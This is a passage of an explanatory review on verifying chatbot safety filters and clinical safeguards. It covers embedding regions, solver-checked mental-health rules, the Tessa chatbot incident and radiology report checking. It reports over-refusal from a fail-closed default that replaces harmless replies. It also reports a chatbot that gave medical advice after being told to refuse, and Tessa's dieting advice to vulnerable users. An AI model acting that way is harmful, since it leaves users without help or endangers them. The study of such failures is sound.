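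The input now has to lie inside the region exactly. The organisers run it through one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and check the output. If the output violates the property exactly, the tool that found the counterexample gets 10 points and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output violates the property only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets 10 points, but tools that claimed a proof lose nothing. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a borderline counterexample may be valid on their machine and not on another.

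A hospital may run a classifier on different hardware from the developer's, or in a compressed version that stores each weight in fewer bits. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* bounds the error that this compression introduces. If the running program's *y* never differs from the exact *y* by more than *e*, then proving that the exact *y* is above *e* guarantees that the program's *y* is above 0.

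## Does a proof about vectors hold for the sentences people write?

All of these proofs are about vectors rather than the sentences people write. Casadio and colleagues study the "embedding gap", the mismatch between a verified region of vectors and the sentences it should represent. Most vectors in a region match no sentence, and sentences with different meanings can share a region.

The two-neuron network in the previous section assigns "risk" to every vector with *x*₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose a developer drew this box around the embeddings of three versions of "I am not safe", which are (0.4, 0.2), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3). If the embedding of "I am safe" is (0.45, 0.15), it lies in the box too. The proof is still correct, but it guarantees that the network will raise a false alarm for "I am safe". Similarly, if a box verified for "no risk" contained the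 embedding of "I am not safe", the network would be certain to miss the risk.

Almost none of the other points in the box represent a sentence. A computer that stores each number in 32 bits can represent about 10^289 vectors of 30 numbers, the size Casadio and colleagues used. A ten-thousand-word vocabulary gives 10^80 twenty-word sequences, which account for at most one in 10^209 of those vectors. A verifier can therefore prove a property of a region that contains no sentence except the one at its centre.

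### Verifiability and generalisability

Two measures describe how useful a set of regions is. A developer chooses regions *S*₁ to *S*ₗ, each with a class that the network *N* should assign throughout the region. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof:

verifiability = (number of regions proved) / *l*

For the other measure, the developer collects new sentences with the intended meaning and computes the set *V* of their embeddings. Generalisability is the share of these that fall inside at least one region:

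generalisability = |*V* ∩ (*S*₁ ∪ … ∪ *S*ₗ)| / |*V*|

If a verifier proves 6 of 10 regions, verifiability is 60%. If 30 of 200 new sentences fall inside the regions, generalisability is 15%. Generalisability includes sentences in regions without a proof, so a high value doesn't mean that proofs cover many sentences.

### The data and the network

Casadio and colleagues measured both on two sets of questions. The R-U-A-Robot dataset has 6,800 variations on "Are you a robot?" and similar-looking questions. The user is asking whether the chatbot is human in 2,720 of them and is asking something else in 3,400. The other 680 are ambiguous, and the researchers added them to the first group as a precaution. The medical-safety dataset has 1,417 medical questions from Reddit and 1,500 questions on other subjects. Experts and crowd workers had graded the medical questions by risk, but the most serious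 grades were so rare that the researchers merged all the grades into one class. As a result, the classifier learned to recognise medical questions but not to tell which ones were dangerous.

A compact language model with 22 million parameters computed the embeddings. The verified network was as small as those in the safeNLP benchmark, with 30 inputs and layers of 128 and 2 neurons. It correctly classified 93.57% of the robot test questions and 94.49% of the medical ones. The main verifiers were ERAN, which is incomplete and uses linear relaxation, and Marabou, which is complete and SMT-based.

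To produce new sentences of the same meaning, the researchers altered the existing ones automatically:

| Level | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Insert, delete, replace, swap or repeat a letter | "Are you a ronot?" |
| Word | Delete, repeat or reorder words, change the verb's number or tense, add or remove a negation | "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" |
| Sentence | Rephrase with a language model | "How long will I be contagious?" becomes "Will I be contagious for long?" |

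For the rephrasing they used Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to rewrite sentences, and later Vicuna-13b, an open chatbot from 2023.

### Small cubes and large ones

The simplest region is a cube around the embedding of one sentence. It contains every vector that differs from that embedding by at most ε in each of the 30 numbers, so its volume is (2ε)^30. Raising ε from 0.005 to 0.05 makes the cube ten times wider and 10^30 times larger. On the medical data, with a region for each of 989 questions, the results were:

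| Region | Verifiability (ERAN) | Verifiability (Marabou) | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | not reported | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Box around Polyjuice rephrasings | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Box around repeated-letter typos | 48.71% | 66.83% | not reported |

The small cubes had high verifiability, but they contained only 10 of the 11,209 altered questions, so the proofs covered almost nothing beyond the original wording. The larger cubes contained over a quarter of the altered questions, but ERAN could prove the property for only one cube in twenty. The pattern was the same on the robot data, where the small cubes had 88.67% verifiability and 1.95% generalisability, while the large ones had 0.00% and 38.47%.

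The trade-off is less steep than it appears from ERAN's results. Marabou proved the property for 37.96% of the large medical cubes, so in many of the cases where ERAN failed, the property was true but ERAN's bounds were too loose to prove it.

The researchers drew a single region around all the medical questions and shrank it until it excluded every non-medical one. This region contained 37.13% of the altered questions, and ERAN could not verify it. Making regions larger therefore doesn't solve the problem.

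### Regions built from rephrasings

A better region follows how sentences vary. Casadio and colleagues altered each question several times, computed the embeddings and drew the smallest box around them. Such a box can be wide in the directions in which rephrasings differ and narrow in the others, whereas a cube has the same width in every direction. Another disadvantage of the cube is that it is centred on the original sentence's embedding. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) reports that, in models that embed both text and images, rephrasing tends to move a sentence's embedding in a particular direction, so the new embeddings are not spread evenly around the original.

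The boxes around Polyjuice rephrasings had about 200 times the volume of the large cubes, yet both verifiers proved more of them, so shape matters as well as size. The gain in generalisability on the medical data was tiny, at 28 more sentences out of 11,209. On the robot data, boxes around word-level changes contained 47.67% of the altered questions, against 38.47% for the large cubes. Part of that gain arose because the test sentences included the same kinds of word-level change as the boxes.

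Even a box includes corners far from every sentence in it. In the example with three versions of "I am not safe", the point (0.45, 0.15) is inside the box but outside the triangle that joins the three embeddings. That triangle is their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The number of operations needed to compute the hull of *p* points in *m* dimensions grows as *p*^(*m*/2), which is about 10^18 for 17 points in 30 dimensions. The researchers instead rotated the axes to follow the main directions of variation in the data, which makes the boxes smaller.

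Multiplying the two measures gives a rough estimate of the share of sentences that a proof covers, assuming that the altered questions are spread evenly over the regions. With Marabou, this share is about 18% for the Polyjuice boxes, 11% for the large cubes and less than 0.1% for the small cubes.

### Training the network to pass

Robust training makes a network easier to verify without changing the regions. At each training step, a program takes a vector in the box and moves it several times, each time in the direction that most increases the network's error. If the vector leaves the box, the program moves it back to the edge. The network then trains on the resulting vector, which is close to the worst case in the box.

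Training on the Polyjuice boxes raised Marabou's verifiability for those boxes from 61.57% to 82.24%, and α,β-CROWN reached 88.41%. Accuracy on the test questions fell by only one percentage point. Adding the rephrasings to the training data instead lowered verifiability to 38.22%, probably because extra examples correct the network at a few points, while the proof requires it to be right everywhere between them.

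On the robot data, training on the word-level boxes raised their verifiability from 11.69% to 45.12%. That dataset is harder because its two classes are closer together. For example, "Are you a chump?" and "Are you a robot?" differ by one word, but only the second calls for disclosure.

A larger embedding model did not help. In later experiments with Vicuna's rephrasings, Casadio and colleagues tried a GPT-based embedding model with 2.7 billion parameters. Marabou verified only 24.92% of the medical boxes even after robust training, compared with more than 70% for the compact model. The boxes drawn from the GPT-based models' embeddings were more than 50 orders of magnitude larger in volume.

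### Sentences of the wrong class

The later experiments also measured how often a verified region contains a sentence of the wrong class. Each box now enclosed a question and up to 16 altered versions of it. The embedding error is the share of boxes that contain at least one altered sentence from the other class:

embedding error = (number of boxes with a sentence of another class) / *l*

On the medical data, none of the 12,709 altered non-medical questions fell inside a verified box. On the robot data, 5 of the 7 experiments found errors, but the worst had them in only 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09%). Those three boxes contained 101 altered questions of the wrong class, such as "You a chump".

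These low rates are encouraging for tasks in which the two classes concern different subjects, as in the medical data. They are weaker evidence for classifying suicide risk, where "I've stopped thinking about killing myself" and "I can't stop thinking about killing myself" share a subject and most of their words. The rates also reflect only errors on sentences in the test set.

The same experiments appear to give a much higher generalisability, but this measure may largely repeat verifiability. With the best medical classifier, 70.6% of 15,530 altered questions fell inside boxes for which Marabou had a proof, and verifiability was 73.47%. 15,530 is also the number of altered questions the researchers generated from the questions in the boxes. If they counted the same sentences, most were inside a box by construction. In all 14 experiments, the two figures differ by at most about three percentage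 points, which fits this explanation.

Even in the earlier experiments, the "new" sentences were altered versions of the questions at the centres of the regions. Those experiments don't measure how many questions from other people would fall inside the regions, and Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that some medical questions lie outside both their dataset and the verified regions.

### Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

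All the regions built from altered sentences rest on the assumption that the alterations don't change a sentence's class. Casadio and colleagues tested this by having two annotators compare 290 altered sentences with the originals. For changes to characters and words, they judged that the original class still applied in 85% to 98% of cases. Vicuna's rephrasings kept the class less often. On the robot data, one annotator judged the class wrong for 20% of them and the other for 24%. The annotators often disagreed about which sentences had changed class (intraclass correlation 0.29), so these rates are approximate.

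If each rephrasing has an independent 20% chance of belonging to the other class, a box drawn around five of them has a 67% chance of containing at least one from that class. The embedding error would not include these rephrasings, because it covers only sentences that started in the other class. The researchers assumed that every alteration of a robot question was still a robot question.

Some of the failures are easy to recognise. Vicuna rephrased "Where did my period go??" as "I seem to have misplaced my period." It turned "Hair loss!" into mock-Shakespearean English, and "How long will I be contagious?" into a question about how many *years* the contagion would last.

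Negation is more dangerous because the altered sentence looks normal. It is one of the word-level changes, and it does little harm on the robot data, where a user who asks "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" should still get an honest answer. On medical questions, it can turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee". The researchers write that they left negation out of the medical data for this reason, but a footnote in the same paper lists it among the changes they used there.

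"I am not safe" differs from "I am safe" by one word. If a developer applied the whole list to "I am safe", the resulting "no risk" box would contain "I am not safe". Robust training would then train the network to label both sentences "no risk", and a successful proof would guarantee that it misses the risk in "I am not safe".

A similarity filter would probably not remove the negated sentence. Casadio and colleagues discarded altered sentences whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original's (1 means the vectors point in the same direction). On the robot data, this filter removed 131 of 17,340 word-level changes. If a sixth of those changes were negations, at least 95% of the negated sentences passed the filter.

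Researchers disagree about how well embeddings represent negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes earlier findings that BERT and other language models often make the same prediction for a sentence and its negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found a clear signal of negation in models that match text with images. Adding "not" moved the vector by 31% of its length, in a broadly similar direction for different concepts. A classifier could learn to use this shift. But if the vector's length stays the same, the two sentences still have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so they remain close by the measure developers use to decide which sentences belong in a region.

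Messages that make several statements raise a related difficulty. "I'm safe tonight, but I've been saving my tablets" contains one reassuring statement and one alarming one. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) tested 48 sentences and found that a sentence's embedding was not a weighted sum of the embeddings of its separate statements. With a compact model of the same family as the one Casadio and colleagues used, the residual was 0.94, where 0 would be a perfect reconstruction and 1 would be none. A developer therefore can't build a reliable region for the whole message by combining regions for its parts. The information is still available in the words, since a language model that compared the texts directly could tell which statements a sentence contained.

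### Slang, irony, dialect, translation and context

The automatic changes imitate typing errors and paraphrase, which are only part of the variation in real messages. Some people write "unalive" for "kill", partly to get past filters on social media, and "I'm dead" usually means something was funny. A rephrasing model that wasn't trained on this slang won't generate it, so the region may not include it.

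With irony, the same words can belong to either class. "Great, another reason to live" could be sincere or bitter, and its embedding is the same in both cases. A larger region or a better verifier can't separate the two, because any classifier that receives only this vector gives both messages the same result.

Dialect can change the meaning of a clinically important statement. In Irish English, "I'm after taking the tablets" means that the speaker has just taken them. A reader from elsewhere might think the speaker wants to take them, and a model trained mostly on American text might make the same error. This error would be serious in a message about an overdose.

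Translation can change how serious a message sounds. The Spanish "me quiero morir" literally means "I want to die", but people also say it when they are embarrassed. A chatbot that translates messages into English before it classifies them could mistake a complaint about a bad date for a crisis. A proof about the English classifier would not cover the translation step.

A message's meaning can also depend on earlier messages. "Yes" means different things after "Have you thought about ending your life?" and "Did you sleep well?", but a model that embeds each message separately gives it the same vector both times. A developer could embed the question and answer together, but would then need regions for pairs of messages, which have many more possible wordings. Even then, an answer such as "same as last time" may depend on a conversation from weeks ago.

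Casadio and colleagues accept that the gap will never close completely. They argue that no program can compute similarity of meaning in general, so no perfect embedding function can exist. They say researchers should therefore measure the errors and report them alongside verifiability.

### A verified classifier as a filter

Casadio and colleagues suggest placing a small verified classifier in front of a chatbot as a filter, rather than verifying the whole chatbot. If the filter classifies a question as safety-critical, it sends the question to a tightly controlled rule-based system instead of the language model. They would accept some false alarms in return for fewer misses, so they verify only the regions of the critical class.

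When Vicuna-13b was told in its prompt to answer every medical question with a fixed refusal, it did so for about 70% of them, and several of those replies went on to give medical advice anyway. Current models would probably do better, but an instruction still comes with no guarantee. The best small classifier tried as an alternative recognised 97.36% of the medical test questions and 95.17% of the altered ones.

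Those last figures are test results, not proofs, and this kind of statistical evidence is all there is for questions outside the verified regions. The filter still misses about one in twenty altered medical questions. If the developer updates the embedding model, a sentence that was inside a verified region gets a different vector and may fall outside it.

The researchers recommend using the boxes and the classifier together, so that either can trigger the filter. But if the program redirects every message whose embedding lies in a box, that rule alone guarantees the result for those messages, even in boxes where the classifier makes mistakes. The proof is more useful when the classifier works by itself, because it shows in advance that no vector in the box will get past the filter.

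Larger filters have not passed such tests so far. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tested three toxic-text classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, using boxes to define regions of harmful content among the vectors inside each model. For every arrangement of boxes tried, the analysis found a vector in a harmful region that the classifier accepts as safe. Some of these vectors may match no sentence, so the result does not show that a user could exploit them, but it does mean there is no proof that the classifiers reject everything in those regions.

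A filter on incoming messages also does not control the chatbot's replies to messages that pass. If the classifier labels a message from someone in crisis as small talk, the language model answers it as small talk.

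## What do solver-checked clinical rules guarantee about a chatbot's replies?

The safeguard that Lyu and colleagues built also controls the chatbot's replies, unlike a filter on incoming messages. It either lets a reply through unchanged, adds a line to it or replaces it. The solver's proof covers the rules used to make this decision, but not the facts that a language model extracts as input to those rules.

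### Four checks and the people who settled them

Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, both members of the research team, settled the content of the rules. The team first drafted checks from published guidelines. The clinicians then corrected them while marking 94 example messages, which exposed cases the drafts had left open. They ended with four checks:

| Check | Fires when | Result |
|---|---|---|
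| Crisis resources | Severity is "crisis" or the context is self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911 | Replace the reply with a message that gives crisis resources |
| Referral | Severity is moderate or above, and the reply does not suggest a licensed professional | Keep the reply and add a referral line |
| Medication | The reply names a medication and gives a dose or an instruction for taking it | Replace the reply |
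| Non-reinforcement | The context is self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or affirms the behaviour | Replace the reply |

Severity is "crisis" if the message contains any of four signals: an indication of harm to self or others, an acute spike in distress, a mention of lethal means, or a question about medication quantities. Otherwise it is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for how much the person's symptoms impair daily life. If several checks fire, a replacement takes priority over an added line.

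The clinicians chose caution in some doubtful cases. For example, if a chatbot tells someone with an eating disorder that 1,200 calories a day is too low, the safeguard replaces the reply because it mentions a numeric target, even though the advice is sound.

Agreement between the two clinicians varied by check. On whether a check was relevant to a message, their Cohen's kappa was 0.501 for referral, 0.723 for non-reinforcement and 0.883 for medication, though only five messages involved medication. They chose the same severity level for 59 of the 94 messages and were within one level on 89. The team resolved disagreements on 52 messages by adopting the more experienced clinician's label, and used the same clinician's written answers to settle the four open questions about the rules. The rules therefore depend heavily on that clinician's judgment, and Lyu and colleagues warn against treating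 them as a broad clinical consensus.

### One message, from text to verdict

Suppose a user writes, "I can't face work any more. How many of my tablets would be too many?" The chatbot drafts the reply, "That sounds exhausting. Please call a crisis line tonight, and tell your therapist how bad work has become." The fact extractor might give the answers in the middle column. The right-hand column shows the value the safeguard uses when the extractor cannot determine a fact.

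| Fact | Answer here | Value if undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| *Message* | | |
| Indicates harm to self or others | no | yes |
| Acute spike in distress | no | yes |
| Mentions lethal means | no | yes |
| Asks about medication quantity | yes | yes |
| Level of distress | moderate | high |
| Level of impairment | moderate | high |
| Context | neither self-harm nor disordered eating | self-harm |
| *Reply* | | |
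| Gives a crisis resource | yes | no |
| Contains 988 or 911 (text match) | no | no |
| Refers to a professional | yes | no |
| Names a medication | no | yes |
| Gives a dose | no | yes |
| Gives an instruction for taking it | no | yes |
| Gives a numeric target | no | yes |
| Affirms the behaviour | no | yes |
| Validates the emotion (not used by any rule) | yes | no |

"I can't face work" does not count as an acute spike because it concerns a situation rather than the person's life. The question about tablets is a crisis signal, so the severity is "crisis". The crisis check fires because the reply mentions a crisis line without giving 988 or 911. The referral check does not fire because the reply mentions a therapist, and nothing in the reply triggers the other two checks. Because the crisis check fired, the safeguard replaces the reply. If the chatbot had written "Please call 988 tonight",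 the reply would have passed unchanged.

Suppose the extractor overlooks the question about quantity and answers "no". Severity falls to "moderate", the reply already contains a referral, and no check fires. The user receives the original reply, which has no crisis number, even though the program applied every rule correctly.

### What the solver proved

Lyu and colleagues proved seven theorems with the SMT solver Z3. Five concern severity. For example, severity is "crisis" exactly when at least one of the four signals is present, and two raised grades never combine into something higher than either. Another theorem describes the crisis check:

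the check fires ↔ (severity = crisis or context = self-harm) and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911

where the double arrow means "exactly when". The seventh confirms an exception that one clinician had specified, that a context of disordered eating never triggers the crisis check unless severity is "crisis".

A separate program checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. It found that each combination leads to exactly one result, that a reply passes exactly when no check fires, and that every check and every result can occur. The total is the product of 16 combinations of the four yes-or-no signals, 16 combinations of the two grades, four context values, and 384 combinations of the nine reply facts. The program excludes the other 128 combinations of reply facts, in which a reply contains 988 or 911 but no crisis resource.

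These theorems are modest. Most follow almost directly from the definitions, and there are so few combinations that a program could have checked all seven theorems without a solver. They are most useful when the rules change. For example, after one clinician decided that self-injury without suicidal intent should also call for a crisis number, the team added that condition and could confirm within seconds that the exception for disordered eating still held.

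The solver checked the definitions beforehand, and ordinary code evaluates them during a conversation, so the same sixteen facts always produce the same verdict. The text match is just as repeatable, but the solver did not check the matching program or its list of phone numbers. That list is American, so a reply that gives a British user the Samaritans' number, 116 123, would fail.

The other fifteen facts are not proved and may differ between runs. When the team ran the extractor three times with a setting that makes its output vary, the verdict changed in 37 of 294 conversations. The team could trace each change to particular facts.

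### How reliable is the fact extractor?

The clinicians' labels test the extractor only indirectly, because the clinicians marked which checks were relevant to each message, not whether each fact was true. They considered the crisis check relevant to 18 of the 94 messages. The extractor's answers produced at least one crisis signal for 15 of those 18 and for 30 of the other 76. Nobody labelled the reply facts, except the one that text matching decides.

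A companion study, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), tested the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, on a different set of facts. The model classified 200 prompts, and the study compared its answers with the most common answer among six human raters. It returned a valid record for 192 prompts. All eight failures were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful and related to self-harm. In those eight cases, the model wrote a refusal or encouraged the person to seek help instead of filling in the record. An extractor that fails this way would be least dependable on harmful messages about self-harm, where failures matter most.

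If the extractor produces an invalid record, the mental-health safeguard runs the extractor once more. If the second record is also unusable, the team sets it aside and the safeguard returns no verdict. In a live chatbot, a developer would have to decide what the user sees then.

The valid records also contained errors, most of them a wrong "yes". On whether a prompt asked for step-by-step instructions, the model agreed with the raters for 139 of 182 prompts, and all 43 errors were a wrong "yes". So were 36 of its 37 errors on whether a prompt had an educational purpose. The model was much more accurate on whether a prompt referred to a specific historical event, with 185 of 191 correct. Developers therefore need an error rate for each fact, because an average would hide these large differences.

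### Rules compared with a language-model judge

A simpler safeguard gives a language model the written rules and asks it directly for a verdict. Lyu and colleagues compared their system with such a judge on 294 single exchanges from a public dataset, each a user's message and a reply from one of five language models. The set included the 94 labelled messages. The other 200 were split evenly among harmless messages, direct crises, indirect requests for information, and cases likely to involve medication or reinforcement. The judge used the same Llama model and rule text as their system but did not receive the text-match result.

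The two methods reached the same verdict on 104 exchanges (35.4%).

| | Rules with extracted facts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis check fired although the reply had 988 or 911 | 0 | 55 |
| False alarms on the crisis check | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
| Misses on the crisis check | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Harmless exchanges with the reply replaced | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Verdicts that changed under varied sampling | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
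| Seconds per exchange | 14.0 | 4.0 |

The zero in the first row is by design, because the text match prevents that error. Only 65 replies contained one of the numbers, so the judge was wrong about most of them. When the same model answered the fact questions, it reported a recognised resource in 54 of the 55 replies. It could find the number when asked about it separately, but its overall verdict did not reflect this.

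The false alarms and misses come from the 94 labelled messages. In 13 exchanges, the reply lacked a crisis number that was required under the clinicians' labels. The judge raised fewer false alarms on the other 81. The methods missed the same number of violations, but 13 violations are too few to show that the methods are equally good at catching them.

Allowing the judge to write out its reasons barely changed overall agreement, which rose to 41.2%, but greatly changed the results of the non-reinforcement check. Without written reasons, the judge fired that check 106 times, and in a random sample of 20 replies, 19 contained neither a numeric target nor an affirmation. With reasons, it fired the check 35 times, and agreement with the rules on that check rose from 63.9% to 88.1%. A developer choosing between the two designs today should compare the rules with a judge that reasons first, and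 should probably use a newer model than Llama-3.3-70B, which dates from 2024.

Every verdict comes with a record of the facts and checks behind it, so a developer who finds a wrongly replaced reply can see whether the extractor misread the message or the clinicians' rule was too broad. Nobody has yet tested whether this record helps an independent auditor find and correct errors.

### The cost of the fail-closed default

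When a fail-closed system can't determine a fact, it assumes the more cautious value. Engineers, not clinicians, originally chose this default, and Lyu and colleagues have no evidence that it catches crises that other policies would miss. They tested the default for over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, on 500 further prompts from an over-refusal benchmark. The prompts were health questions adapted from harmful originals, and most of the safety models used to select them had judged them harmless. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the replies.

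The team ran the safeguard on the same 500 exchanges before and after revising it. They added the clinicians' decisions to the rules, including the new condition on self-injury and a narrower definition of an acute spike in distress, and reworded the extractor's questions. The safeguard replaced 30 replies (6.0%) before the revision and 80 (16.0%) after it.

Because the system stores its facts, the team could separate the two causes. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one verdict in 500, while applying the old rules to the new facts produced 74 replacements. The reworded questions therefore account for 44 of the 50 extra replacements.

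Most of the replacements had a single cause. In 56 exchanges, the extractor did not give a permitted answer to the question about an acute spike in distress. A repair program recovered these records with the fact marked as "undetermined". The default then turned this into "yes", which set severity to "crisis", and the safeguard replaced all 56 replies. Among the other 444 exchanges, the safeguard replaced 5.4% of replies, down slightly from 6.5% before the revision. The solver could not have detected any of this, because the formal rules do not include the wording of the questions.

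Besides replacing some replies, the safeguard added a referral line to 364 of the 500. In 359 of those 364, the extractor had left the level of distress or impairment undetermined. Only 56 replies (11.2%) passed unchanged. People who ask general health questions often give no sign of distress, and the instructions did not say whether the extractor should then answer "none" or "undetermined". A clearer instruction might remove many of the added lines, but the team has not tested one.

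They calculated what two other policies would have done with the same facts. If the safeguard ignored undetermined facts, it would leave 471 replies unchanged, add a referral line to 5 and replace 24. If it sent every exchange with an undetermined fact to a person, staff would have to review 431 of the 500. The clinicians saw the measured drawbacks and these options in August 2026 and kept the cautious default.

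The default matters much less on the earlier 294 exchanges, where ignoring undetermined facts would change only two verdicts. So at least 20 of the 22 replacements among the harmless exchanges must have come from definite answers. One likely cause is the self-injury condition. It changes 42 of the 294 verdicts, and judging by the clinicians' labels, the extractor seems to report a self-harm context too often.

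A definite but wrong answer can also cause a miss, which the fail-closed default does not prevent. This could easily happen when a risk becomes apparent only over several messages, because the safeguard reads one exchange at a time. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the safeguard is not ready for users. Its replacement messages and referral line are also placeholders that the clinicians have not yet approved.

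### A safeguard that reads the whole conversation

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard in which a small classifier reads the conversation so far and flags possible risk. A larger language model then reviews each flag to rule out metaphors, past events and academic questions. If it confirms the risk, a program adds a clinical protocol to the chatbot's instructions before the chatbot replies.

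The protocol requires the chatbot to ask a clarifying question when the risk is ambiguous. None of the three policies above includes this option. If someone writes "I'm done with all of this", the chatbot can ask what they mean instead of assuming a crisis or ignoring the possibility of one.

Five psychologists labelled 662 conversations between a chatbot and a language model playing a patient. The safeguard flagged 92% of the conversations with risk and left 85% of the safe ones unflagged. It flagged only 57% of the individual messages that at least one psychologist had marked as risky. On average, its first flag came about two turns after the psychologists' first, although the median difference was zero. Even so, the estimated probability of a proper response to risk rose from 62.9% to 88.5% with GPT-5-chat, and from 28.3% to 87.5% with the open model Qwen3.5-27B.

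These results are promising, but the patients were simulated and nine of the ten researchers work for Sword Health, the company that sponsored the study. The design also doesn't guarantee that any particular reply will follow the protocol. A developer could, however, add a text match for 988, the crisis line's number, to guarantee that the reply includes it whenever the safeguard confirms a risk of suicide.

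### The Tessa incident

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website from 2022. In March 2023, NEDA told its helpline staff that it would close the helpline and direct people to Tessa instead. In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had previously had an eating disorder, tried the chatbot. It advised her to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that a psychologist reproduced the problem. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30.

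The researchers who designed Tessa gave it only prewritten replies. Michigan Public reports that Cass, the company that ran it, later added a feature that generated new answers. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it. A proof about the prewritten replies would not have covered the generated ones. Prewritten replies could also be harmful. Cass said an earlier complaint, about advice to choose "healthy" snacks, concerned a scripted reply.

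Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, propose a safeguard for such cases, although they describe Tessa as a purely scripted chatbot, which conflicts with Cass's account. In their design, a language model writes an answer and then a verdict on whether that answer is safe. A program discards the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" or unreadable, then searches any remaining answer for forbidden words and numbers.

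The final search would have kept working after Tessa's upgrade because it does not depend on how the chatbot produces its text. It catches only text that matches its patterns. One pattern in the paper matches a number followed by "calories" and would have caught the 2,000-calorie limit, but none of the paper's three example patterns matches "lose 1 to 2 pounds per week".

Reddy and Reddy tested several versions on 50 harmful and 50 safe prompts written by a language model. A strict instruction alone blocked 11 of the harmful prompts, a keyword filter on the prompts blocked 26, and the combined answer and verdict blocked all 50. A program that refused every question would also have blocked all 50, so judging this result requires knowing how many safe prompts each version blocked, which Reddy and Reddy recorded but did not publish.

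## Does checking with a solver make clinical reasoning by language models more reliable?

The safeguards in the previous section check a reply for features such as a phone number or a dose. A solver can also check a clinical conclusion, by testing whether it follows from the facts a language model stated or extracted. Researchers have tried this on radiology reports, trial eligibility and treatment guidelines, using broadly similar designs. A language model turns a note or report into typed facts, and people or models write the clinical rules as formulas beforehand. A solver or a simpler program then applies the rules to the facts. Depending on its design, the system accepts the model's conclusion, removes it, or replaces it with the one that follows from the rules.

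### An impression that does not follow from the findings

A radiology report has a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which gives the diagnosis. Suppose a model looks at a chest X-ray and writes:

Findings: The left costophrenic angle is blunted. No consolidation. Impression: Pneumonia.

The costophrenic angle is the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs, and fluid around the lung (a pleural effusion) often blunts it. Consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus instead of air. With *b* for blunting, *c* for consolidation, *e* for effusion and *p* for pneumonia, the extracted facts are *b* and not *c*. Two much simplified rules might be

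*b* → *e*

*c* → *p*

To test whether pneumonia follows, the solver searches for a case in which the facts and rules hold but the patient does not have pneumonia:

*b* and not *c* and (*b* → *e*) and (*c* → *p*) and not *p*

The solver finds a case in which the patient has a blunted angle and an effusion but no consolidation and no pneumonia, so the findings do not support the impression. When it searches for a case that fits the findings but has no effusion, it finds none, because *b* implies *e*. Effusion therefore follows from the findings, but the impression omits it.

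Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, apply this test to every diagnosis on a fixed list. It has four possible results:

| | Follows from the findings | Does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the impression | Supported | Unsupported |
| Not stated | Missed | Correctly excluded |

An "unsupported" diagnosis may still be correct, since the findings may describe the patient's pneumonia badly. If the findings contradict the rules, every diagnosis counts as "supported", so a developer should rule out such a contradiction first.

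Singh and colleagues treat any finding that a radiology report does not clearly affirm as absent, because radiologists usually mention what they consider significant. "Possible blunting" would probably become "no blunting". The mental-health safeguard instead fails closed, defaulting to the more cautious value.

### What the filter removes

GPT-5.2 drafted the rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians audited them. Singh and colleagues then tested seven models that write reports from images, using five collections of chest X-rays. They measured how many of the stated diagnoses followed from the findings, and how many of the diagnoses that followed were stated in the impression:

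| Model | Stated diagnoses that follow | Diagnoses that follow and are stated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% | 42.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.5% | 71.1% |
| Llava-Vicuna-7B | 47.5% | 20.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B rarely stated an unsupported diagnosis, but it left out more than half of those that its own findings implied.

The paper lists these figures as precision and recall. It defines the "soundness" and "completeness" of a report with the same two formulas (the words mean something different for a verifier), yet it gives much higher values for them, such as 98.1% and 97.2% for MedGemma-27B. These values fit another calculation, in which errors are a share of all pairs of an image and a diagnosis. Most of those pairs are easy because the report neither states nor implies the diagnosis.

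Two of the collections, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, have a reference label for each diagnosis. On these, Singh and colleagues deleted every unsupported diagnosis and compared the rest with the labels. Classifier precision rose for all seven models on both collections, by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points. Recall, the share of true diagnoses that the system states, fell every time, by 1.0 to 9.2 points.

They describe the loss as small, but judging by the published figures, it was sometimes large. On NIH-CXR14, the filter removed more than half of MedGemma-27B's wrong diagnoses and only about 9% of its correct ones. On CheXpert, it removed just over 40% of both, so a diagnosis that followed from the model's findings was hardly more likely to be right than one that did not. Recall on CheXpert fell from an already low 14% or so to about 8%, and classifier precision barely improved.

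Most of the labels in both collections come from programs that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' original reports, so the labels contain errors too. Clinicians checked the rules, but no clinician judged the filtered reports.

### Valid conclusions from invented findings

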